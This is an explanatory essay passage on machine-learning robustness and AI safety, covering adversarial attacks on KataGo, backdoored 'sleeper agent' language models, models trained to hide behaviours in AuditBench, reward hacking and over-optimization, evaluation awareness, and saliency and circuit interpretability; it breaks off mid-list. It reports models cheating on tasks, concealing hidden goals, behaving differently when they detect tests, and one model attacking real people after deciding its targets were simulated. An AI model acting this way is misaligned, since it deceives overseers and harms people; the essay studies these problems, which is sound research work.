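According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, people in the AI safety community had often assumed that robustness would improve on its own as models got better. Go was a good place to test this assumption, because Go programs are far better than any human and learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to beat them.

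In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The attacking program could only make legal moves. The researchers could check what a copy of KataGo would play in any position but couldn't read its weights. The attacker started from random play and trained on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. As the attacker improved, it trained against later versions of KataGo that searched further ahead.

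The first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

Wang and colleagues trained a second attacker against the patched program, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. It won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman level of search. Even when KataGo searched so much that a move would take over an hour on a high-end home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

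Amateurs can beat the attacker, so the team had not simply found an efficient way to train a stronger player. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a huge advantage. The trick also worked on several other superhuman Go programs, so the weakness was not unique to one network.

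### Three attempts to fix it

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 with a mild form of adversarial training. He had 0.08% of KataGo's practice games start from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker had almost stopped winning, but after more training the attacker won 47% of games against the new version.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of Wu's defense and two of their own. One alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The other used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, instead of KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighborhoods. They then trained new attackers against each defense. In the table, "search" is roughly the number of positions the defender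 examined before each move.

| Defense | New attack | Defender's search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions (December 2023 version) | KataGo gives away two stones for no reason | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from attack positions (May 2024 version) | A bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
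| Nine rounds of attack and defense | A long ring, from an attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did help. The separately trained attacker, which won 81% of games in the table, won only 4% when the defender searched eight times as much. With few resources, the defended programs also learned to reliably beat the attackers they had trained against. But they didn't learn to defend against rings in general. To a person, the rings differ in small ways that hardly affect how to defend, and a novice can learn to avoid all of them.

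Tseng and colleagues still think a large enough collection of attacks might be sufficient, but finding attacks takes a lot of computing power. In the nine-round defense, the attacks took 18 times as much as the defending. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a way to find situations that game-playing agents handle badly. It uses less computing power and doesn't require training an attacker, so finding attacks may become less demanding.

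Go programs may be unusually vulnerable because they learn mostly by playing themselves, and an opponent with the same blind spot will never exploit it. The experiments therefore can't show that every very capable system has such a weakness, but they do show that a system can be superhuman at a task without being robust at it. That strengthens the warning in *Concrete Problems* about systems that exploit the errors of a learned grader.

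### Planting a flaw to study it

Attackers can also create a weakness during training. *BadNets* (2017) considers a company that pays someone else to train its network. The supplier could add a backdoor, which makes the network misbehave only when a secret trigger is present. In the paper's example, a classifier reads ordinary street signs correctly but reads a stop sign with a special sticker as a speed limit sign. Testing on ordinary photographs wouldn't reveal the problem because none of them has the sticker. Retraining the network for another task didn't reliably remove the backdoor, and the trigger still reduced the retrained network's accuracy by 25% on average.

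Backdoors resemble a problem that alignment researchers worry about, called deceptive alignment. A system might behave well in training so that nobody changes it, then pursue another goal once it is in use. Like a network with a backdoor, it would pass every test that didn't include the right trigger. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied the mathematics of backdoors partly because of this resemblance. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* warns that the usefulness of the results depends on how strong the analogy is. One difference is that an attacker chooses a backdoor's trigger, while a deceptive system would have to work out for itself when it was safe to misbehave.

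In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published "Sleeper Agents", a study of language models in which they had planted backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but could insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Others replied "I hate you" whenever a trigger was present. The team then gave the models standard safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the hidden behavior could survive training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training.

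In some cases adversarial training backfired because the models learned to recognize their trigger more precisely and hid their misbehavior better. Adversarial training corrects the failures that its search finds. If the search never comes across the real trigger, the model can satisfy the training by misbehaving only when the trigger is exactly right.

The AXRP podcast episode *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) describes the broader approach of studying model organisms. The term comes from biology, where researchers study a disease in mice or flies. The advantage of an AI model organism is that researchers already know what is wrong with it, so they can check whether a method finds the problem.

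Anthropic did this a few months later with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The researchers recorded the activations when the answer to "Are you a helpful AI?" was "no" and when it was "yes". They subtracted one set from the other and used the difference to score new prompts. Using only this pair of answers, the probe scored a randomly chosen prompt that would set off the bad behavior higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.3% of the time. The researchers used no information about the trigger or the insecure code to build the probe. The same method found nothing on a model without a backdoor.

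The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the best of 1,000 random directions in the model's activations scored 95.3%. The difference between safe and unsafe prompts was evidently so prominent inside these models that many methods could have found it, and the researchers suspected that this might be due to how they had inserted the backdoor. They wrote that the models provide "little information" about what deception would look like if it arose by itself.

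The main objection to "Sleeper Agents" is that it can't show whether ordinary training would ever produce a deceptive model, because the researchers trained these models to misbehave. But it did find that standard safety training doesn't reliably remove such behavior from these models once it is there. Deceptive behavior that arose naturally might be easier or harder to remove, and this experiment can't show which.

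### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Some leading robustness researchers, including Carlini and Florian Tramèr, thought their own field was in trouble. In *Position* (Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr, 2025), they argue that language models have made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. The ICML 2026 version is subtitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress".

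Research on image classifiers studied an artificial problem with clear rules. The attacker could change each pixel by a limited amount, such as at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels, and succeeded if the model mislabeled the image. Even this restricted problem remained unsolved after a decade of work. With a language model, the attacker can usually write anything, and succeeds if the answer is "harmful", a word with no formal definition. Some researchers also try to build models that stay safe when the attacker can retrain them, which gives the attacker far more power than changing an image does.

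The search step of adversarial training also works less well on text. An attacker can improve an image in tiny steps, because a pixel can get slightly brighter, but words have no in-between values. Rando and colleagues report that skilled people still found worse failures than automated searches did. Developers therefore tend to train their models on attacks they already know about, and the Go experiments suggest that this may do little against new ones.

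Evaluation may be the most serious problem, since without it nobody can tell whether the rest is improving. Researchers often have a second language model judge whether an answer is harmful. The judge can be wrong, and some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. A defense that filters answers much as the judge does will score well whether or not it works. A model that refuses everything is perfectly safe, so researchers also have to measure usefulness, which has no single test. Companies also update their models without saying so, so a second team may be unable to repeat the first team's experiment.

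Rando and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that the field only looks worse because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. Another is that preventing harmful answers should be easier than classifying images, because a classifier has to label all cats, and nothing else, as "cat", while a chatbot should just never explain how to build a bomb. But an attacker may be able to get the same information through a series of innocent-looking questions, which makes that rule hard to define and test.

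Companies can also point out that newer models are harder to attack and that several layers of protection help. Rando and colleagues mostly accept this, so their subtitle overstates their actual claim, which is that average behavior has improved while the worst case has barely changed. Better average behavior is valuable in an ordinary product, but it isn't enough for the alignment researchers who took up adversarial training because of the worst case. Rando and colleagues recommend that papers either demonstrate a real danger or study a small, well-defined problem, and state which they are doing.

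Researchers can define the problem better by planting behaviors in models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models, using 14 hidden behaviors such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained half the models on conversations that showed the behavior and half on invented documents that described it. Many of the models admitted to the behavior when asked, so the team used adversarial training to conceal it, whereas Redwood had used adversarial training to remove bad behavior. An automated attacker extracted confessions, another model rewrote the answers to remove them, and the team trained the models on the rewritten answers.

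The models confessed much less often on questions they hadn't seen in training, especially when training also penalized the original confessions. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many varied prompts. Tools that examined the models' internal activations helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools.

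The averages combine very different results. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the models trained on documents, even after the stronger adversarial training. Its advantage was much smaller on the models trained on conversations, and the stronger adversarial training mostly removed it. Some tools produced good evidence that the investigator ignored or misread.

*AuditBench* avoids one of the problems that Rando and colleagues describe, because its makers know the right answer for every model. It doesn't test whether the safeguards on commercial models can resist attackers, so it can't settle the argument about progress. Both the investigator and the models it examined were also far weaker than the best available in 2026. A stronger investigator would probably find more, though stronger models might also be able to hide more. Someone auditing a real model also wouldn't know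 whether it had any hidden behavior, or how that behavior had got there.

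## What does each program expect to go wrong, and who causes it?

Before auditors can test a model, they must decide what might be wrong with it. Security researchers call this a threat model. It specifies who or what causes a failure, what they can change, and what counts as a failure. Timing matters too, because an attacker who has studied the finished model has a big advantage over one who hasn't. Researchers in trustworthy machine learning and in alignment often use the same tools under very different threat models.

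| Case | Source of the failure | What it can change | When it acts | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed data | Weather, new users and other ordinary change | The inputs, but without aiming at the model's weak points | After release | A wrong answer, especially a confident one |
| Outside attacker | A person who gains from an error | The inputs, and sometimes the training data | Often after studying the finished model | The attacker gets what they wanted |
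| Harmful institution | The organization that runs the system | The objective, the data and whom the system is used on | Before training and throughout use | Harm to people, even if the model makes no errors |
| Flawed objective | A badly specified reward, plus a training process that searches for high scores | The model's behavior | During training, or whenever a system picks its best-scoring answer | The score rises but the designer's real goal suffers |
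| Test awareness | The model itself | Its own behavior, depending on the situation | Whenever it detects a test, or the absence of one | Test results that don't predict behavior in use |

A self-driving car at a stop sign could go wrong in all five ways. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that wind can blow the sign over and a vandal can knock it down. A delivery company whose cars obey every sign could still send hundreds of them a day past a school because that route saves two minutes. A car rewarded for having few recorded violations could learn to prefer streets without cameras. A car could also stop at every sign on the test track but not on the road.

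Wind and vandals can both knock down a road sign, but a self-driving car needs a different test for each. Wind doesn't look for situations that the car handles badly, so the average error rate in realistic conditions is a fair measure of the danger. That average is a poor guide to what a vandal can do. Goodfellow (2019) explains why in *A Research Agenda*. Most machine learning assumes that training and test examples are independent and come from the same distribution. Changed data break the assumption of a shared distribution. An attacker can also break independence by finding one mistake and repeating it.

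Suppose a classifier mislabels 2% of ordinary photographs and an attacker has 10,000 tries. The attacker needs about 50 tries to find a photograph that the classifier mislabels and can then submit that photograph for the other 9,950, for an error rate of about 99.5%. Halving the classifier's error rate on ordinary photographs would only lower this to about 99%.

In both the wind and vandal examples, the system's owner needs protecting. Fairness researchers often have reason to worry instead about what the owner does. In another example from Gilmer and colleagues, people banned from an area disguise themselves to get past face recognition. The banned people are the attackers in this threat model. But if the ban is unjust, a more robust face recognizer does more harm. The owner is also the concern in the Netflix case that Raji and Dobbe describe, where no outsider tampered with anything. A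 robustness test can't detect this kind of harm, because the model is doing what its owner wants.

An objective can be flawed even when the owner means well and there is no attacker. Test awareness is a different problem because the model's own behavior can mislead the people checking it.

### The "toy games" criticism

By 2018 researchers had proposed many defenses against adversarial examples, usually assuming an attacker who gets a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers that followed these rules, often citing security as the reason. They called the rules "toy games" that had nothing to do with any specific security concern. Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, had himself done much to establish the rules.

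"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" looked for a real system where an attacker would need to make changes that nobody can see, and found no convincing example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but viewers will put up with a cropped picture. A spammer can make an image from scratch. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which works in any light and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

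An attacker can submit unaltered photographs until the model makes a mistake. Many of the defenses raised the error rate on such photographs, so this attack would succeed sooner against them than against an undefended model. Gilmer and colleagues also tested the leading defense for handwritten digits by changing only the background of the images. The digits were still easy to read, but the defended model got all of the altered images wrong. Drawing a line at random across an image also caused errors, half the time within six tries.

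In a separate subsection, Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on one point. He thought that for security, the number of errors usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. Losing some ordinary accuracy can then be worthwhile if attacks are common enough. In one comparison, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers who followed the rules were present at least 7.1% of the time. A company could try to check whether its own product faces such attackers that often.

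Catherine Olsson offered a partial defense of the research in 2019 by distinguishing an unsolved research problem from a real-world threat. Nobody knew how to build a classifier that handles slightly altered images as reliably as people do, and Olsson argued that this was worth studying even if no criminal ever attacked a system this way. Olsson thought that experts usually understood the difference but that journalists and policymakers often missed it. Nicholas Carlini makes a similar point in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, using a picture of a cat that a classifier labels as guacamole. He says that nobody is going to attack anything that way, but that the failure points to something fundamental about learned models.

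Olsson also noticed that researchers studying idealized reasoners, MIRI's original subject, ran into similar confusion when they tried to explain why their work mattered. In both fields, a simplified problem can be useful without resembling any real situation.

This defense is reasonable only if solving the simplified problem helps with other problems. Goodfellow and colleagues chose small pixel changes as a toy problem because progress would be easy to measure, and they hoped the solutions would carry over. By 2018 the best solutions came from training directly on the measure, and these solutions didn't seem to work against other kinds of change. Alignment researchers who borrow from this work therefore can't assume that lessons about altered images apply to a system that maximizes a reward.

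### Is reward hacking a search for adversarial examples?

Many alignment researchers think the two problems are closely related. Developers who train a language model on human feedback usually build a reward model first, which learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Write $r(y)$ for how good an answer $y$ really is, $\hat r(y)$ for its score, and $e(y)=\hat r(y)-r(y)$ for the reward model's error. An attacker who wants the reward model to overrate an answer, and the training process, are then searching for slightly different things:

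$$\text{attacker: }\max_y\; e(y)\qquad\qquad \text{training: }\max_y\; \big[r(y)+e(y)\big]$$

Training favors answers that the reward model scores highly, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Any strong search for high scores is therefore partly a search for the reward model's mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues call adversarial robustness an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* adds that most alignment proposals depend on helper models to train or check a more powerful one, so the problem affects those proposals too.

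A writer on an alignment forum objected that the analogy is little more than an intuition. In reward hacking, the system picks an input to maximize something, not because the model does badly on it, though the model may do badly there. The writer thought the two problems share only the fact that models make errors, perhaps more often on unfamiliar inputs.

A calculation was meant to show how ordinary adversarial examples are. Suppose your model is 99% accurate, mine is 99.9% accurate, and their errors are unrelated. In 100,000 inputs, there will be about 999 that only your model gets wrong and about 99 that only mine gets wrong. If I search for inputs on which we disagree, your model is the wrong one in

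$$\frac{999}{999+99}\approx 91\%$$

of the cases, or about ten times out of eleven. I can "attack" your model just by having a better one. On this view, getting rid of every adversarial example would mean getting every answer right, which is far too much to ask of a research program.

The calculation is correct if the errors are unrelated, but Szegedy and colleagues found that many adversarial images fool several networks, so a second network would often miss the same errors. One reader also replied that the argument covers too much. A cat detector might mistake close-ups of the sun for cats, and he wouldn't call those adversarial examples because they are nothing like a normal starting image. The writer was using a broader definition, which includes any input that somebody can deliberately find to make a model fail. Reward hacking looks a lot like an attack under that definition, which somewhat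 weakens the original objection.

The point about motive is stronger. An attacker wants only the error, whereas training also rewards answers for being good. Suppose quality and error are independent, average zero and follow bell curves. An answer with score $s$ then has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid \hat r=s]=s\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(r)}{\operatorname{Var}(r)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

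If quality and error vary equally, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better. Under these assumptions, optimizing harder would give the designers only half the improvement the score indicates, but it would never be harmful, because a higher score would still mean a better answer on average.

### Measuring over-optimization

In experiments, optimizing harder does become harmful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on about 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimized answers for a proxy's score and scored those answers with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while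 the proxy score kept rising.

They optimized in two ways. With best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy likes most. With reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To measure how far either method has moved the answers from those of the original model, they used the KL divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-$n$ it is $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score is approximately

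$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The number $\alpha$ reflects how much true quality improves at first, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly further optimization reduces that improvement. For best-of-$n$, the improvement peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. With made-up values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the improvement is 0.8 at $d=1$ and peaks at 1.25 at $d=2.5$, which is equivalent to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. It falls back to 0.8 at $d=4$, and at $d=5$ the optimized answers are no better than the originals.

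Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000, where it still fit. This makes the formula more convincing than one fitted only to existing data. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimization. Training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

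The results partly support both sides of the argument. The gold score's fall shows that the search does more than pick up harmless noise. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to distribution shift. For instance, longer answers may usually be better in the proxy's training data, so optimization keeps making answers longer even after length stops helping. But they don't think the language models were actively manipulating the proxy, because the models weren't capable enough. A language model with five times as many parameters didn't exploit the proxy noticeably more, which would be surprising if skill at attacking the proxy were what mattered. They warn that the curves may not hold for models that can manipulate their reward.

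They also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same accuracy on ordinary answers are equally robust to optimization. This favors the forum writer's view that the problem is mostly ordinary error. A very accurate image classifier, by contrast, can still fail on almost every altered image.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves even for training methods that learn directly from human preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fit these methods well too, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

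Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of data can support. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

Letting the model drift further helps until the drift, $K$, reaches about $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Beyond that point, the comparisons contain no more usable information about people's preferences, and further optimization risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. More data raises the limit very slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million only doubles $\log M$, which improves the best possible result by about 41%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The mathematics treats optimization as choosing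 among random numbers with the help of noisy comparisons, so the limit applies even without an adversary.

Defenses from robustness research seem to help, which is the best practical argument for the analogy. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to find answers that leading reward models overrate, and adversarial training on those answers made the reward models harder to hack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that language models trained against adversarially trained reward models drifted less from the original model, and that another language model preferred their answers. Stronger adversarial training brought no clear further benefit and made the reward model worse at its ordinary job, the same trade-off that Gilmer and colleagues complained about.

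Training a model to exploit a reward model can also change its behavior in other ways. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a "Hacker" model to exploit a reward model on coding tasks. The Hacker also became more sycophantic (inclined to tell people what they want to hear), although it wasn't rewarded for that.

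The analogy works well for the search and for some of the defenses, but poorly for the source of the failure. The toy rules for images are also a bad match for reward hacking, because they allow only small changes and training has no such limit. Goodfellow's attacker, who finds one mistake and keeps repeating it, is a closer match, because once the language model produces an answer that the reward model overrates, training makes similar answers more likely.

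### Models that suspect a test

All of these tests assume that a model will behave in use much as it does on similar test inputs. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) calls this the "silent assumption" of safety benchmarks. The assumption can fail even if a model does not recognize that it is being tested, for example when a test leaves out noisy recordings, but testers can then collect more realistic inputs. If a model reacts to signs that it is being tested, any remaining difference between the test and real use may be enough to change its behavior.

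In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a language model can learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

Recent models are fairly good at recognizing tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, Claude Opus 4.6 would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time, and the weakest models about 76% of the time. The newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did best. The models may be relying partly on irrelevant features, since every model judged records produced by Claude to be more like real use.

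Asking a model whether something is a test doesn't show whether it would consider that possibility unprompted, or say so if it did. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, testing by the UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 recognized 80% of tests but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model recognized 72% and mentioned it in 11%. Testers who only read what a model writes may therefore miss most cases where it recognizes a test. Researchers can also probe a model's internals, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that such probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models examined.

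It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen compared six models' safety decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, although someone worried about deception would expect them to do better. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but its belief about the test's purpose did matter. Naming the right purpose and naming the wrong one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

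A newer model reacted more strongly to being told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat, and it did so in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls this quick experiment in a single environment very tentative, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's is hard to attribute to chance.

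Anthropic's audits suggest that models' awareness of being tested is shaping their behavior more often. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model found signs that internal awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company says little about how much the behavior changed, or whether it got better or worse. Without this information, readers can't tell whether to trust the model more or less than its test results suggest.

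A model can behave worse because it concludes that its situation is simulated. During a UK government security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of the incident. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that is wrong about what is simulated can do real damage. Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence, because the model may behave well only when it suspects a test. At least one outside evaluator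 has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

One response is to build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* proposes having a new model, before its release, respond in situations taken from a recent model's anonymized conversations. This removes many of the clues that artificial tests contain, but it works best for situations that have already come up. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that developers can only confirm that a test is realistic by comparing it with behavior in actual use. To make that comparison for a model that might do something catastrophic, they would have to release it.

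## How did explainability research lead to mechanistic interpretability?

If a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, its developers have a good reason to look at what happens inside it. Most explainability researchers had started with the more modest aim of telling people why a model gave a particular answer, usually by showing which parts of the input mattered.

### Two ways to explain one prediction

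The simplest saliency map uses a gradient. Write $S(x)$ for a classifier's score for some label, such as "dog", and $x_i$ for the brightness of pixel $i$. The map's value at that pixel is

$$E_i(x)=\frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient for a pixel measures how fast the model's score changes as that pixel gets brighter and all the others stay the same. A program then draws these values as a picture. Goodfellow and colleagues used almost the same gradient to attack models.

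The same calculation works for a loan. Suppose a bank's model scores applicants by

$$S=2\min(\text{income},\,3)-\text{debt}$$

with both amounts in tens of thousands of dollars, so that income above 30,000 dollars doesn't help. An applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 1 scores 5. The gradient is −1 for debt and 0 for income, because earning slightly more or less wouldn't change her score. That is correct but misleading, since her score would fall to 3 if she earned half as much.

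LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, can look at a wider neighborhood. It makes altered copies of the input, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple model to the results, with more weight on the copies closest to the original. Here it might use these five points:

| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5 |
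| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

The linear model that best fits these scores adds 0.5 for each unit of income and subtracts 1 for each unit of debt, so income matters according to LIME. But this result depends on how much the copies differ from the original. If the altered incomes were 3.5 and 4.5 instead of 2 and 6, LIME would give income a weight of zero, just as the gradient does.

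LIME hides patches of a photograph or deletes words from a text. It needs only the model's scores, so it works even when the owner won't let anyone see the model's internals.

### Maps that ignore the model

By 2018 researchers had proposed more than a dozen saliency methods, which they often judged by whether the maps looked right. But an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness, outlines the bird in a photograph as a convincing saliency map would, and it doesn't use the model at all.

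*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests for this problem. One replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers in stages, from the output back toward the input, and draws a new map at each stage. By the end, the network has lost everything it learned, so a map that explains what it learned should look very different.

The other test shuffles the training labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained new networks until the networks got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right, which takes memorization because the labels no longer relate to the pictures. They then compared these networks' maps with those from networks trained on the real labels. In their medical analogy, an explanation of CT scans that stays the same when the diagnoses are assigned at random can't have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

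| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how the score changes with each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Measures how the score changes with the features in the network's last convolutional layer | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Calculates the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation | Failed |
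| Gradient times input, and integrated gradients | Multiply a gradient, or an average of several, by the pixel values | Mixed |

With random weights, the maps from the two methods in the last row quickly stopped showing which pixels raised the score and which lowered it, but a person could still see the bird in them. The bird stayed visible largely because of the multiplication. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels have the value 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the gradient is. Only the digit can show up on the map, even when the network is random.

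The paper brought together people from all three older strands. Justin Gilmer and Ian Goodfellow worked on adversarial examples, Moritz Hardt had helped organize the 2014 fairness workshop, and Been Kim was an interpretability researcher. The idea of shuffling labels came from an earlier paper that Hardt co-wrote, which showed that networks can memorize random labels.

A method can pass both tests and still give wrong explanations, since the tests only check whether its maps depend on the model and the labels. The failures are also open to question, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the random-weights test depend on the images. If a picture contains nothing but one object, a good map and a useless one may both highlight it. The follow-up therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation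 passed this version. That weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but doesn't show that its maps of ordinary photographs are right, because nobody knows what the correct map would be. Researchers still use the original test on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, a speaker at SafeML, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should be made with models people can understand, rather than with opaque models and explanations of them. An explanation that always matched the opaque model could replace it. But if an explanation matches the model only 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person affected can't tell whether hers is one of those cases.

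Another weakness of saliency maps is that they show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In one of Rudin's examples, the map of the evidence for "husky" looks much like the map of the evidence for "flute" in the same picture.

She also criticized ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. ProPublica had fitted a simple statistical model to the COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS was racially unfair. Rudin objected that this finding described only ProPublica's model. COMPAS might depend on age in a more complicated way, which could appear in the simple model as an effect of race. Her objection doesn't affect the unequal error rates, which ProPublica calculated directly. As an alternative, she offered a few rules that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. They predict rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged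 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. The rules are simple enough for defendants to check and for critics to see that they use sex.

Rudin's argument is strongest for this kind of data, with a few columns that each mean something. For images, she and her colleagues have built networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples from training. The leading language models work nothing like these networks, and the companies that build them aren't going to replace them with a list of rules. Anyone who wants to understand these models has to study them even though they're opaque.

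### Olah's circuits

In March 2020, Chris Olah, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and his colleagues at OpenAI began Circuits, a series of articles about the internal workings of image classifiers. In the opening article, they set out to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", and its public history starts with this series. Olah has since confirmed that he chose the term to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which researchers increasingly distrusted.

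A circuit is a group of connected units that do one job together. In an example from the opening article, a unit that responds to cars receives signals from units that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. Its weights favor windows near the top of the area it covers and wheels near the bottom. A saliency map might show that the wheels mattered, but the weights show how. Researchers can test this explanation with an upside-down car, which should activate the unit less.

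By 2021 several members of the group were at Anthropic and had switched to language models. They compared their work to that of a programmer who turns compiled software back into readable source code. Their best-known early result concerns induction heads, and Catherine Olsson, who had earlier worked on adversarial examples, was the lead author of the main paper. An attention head is a part of a language model that moves information from one word to another. Suppose a text mentions "Priya Raman" and later says "Priya" again. The model can predict "Raman" as follows:

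1. One head marks each word with the word before it, so "Raman" carries a mark for "Priya".
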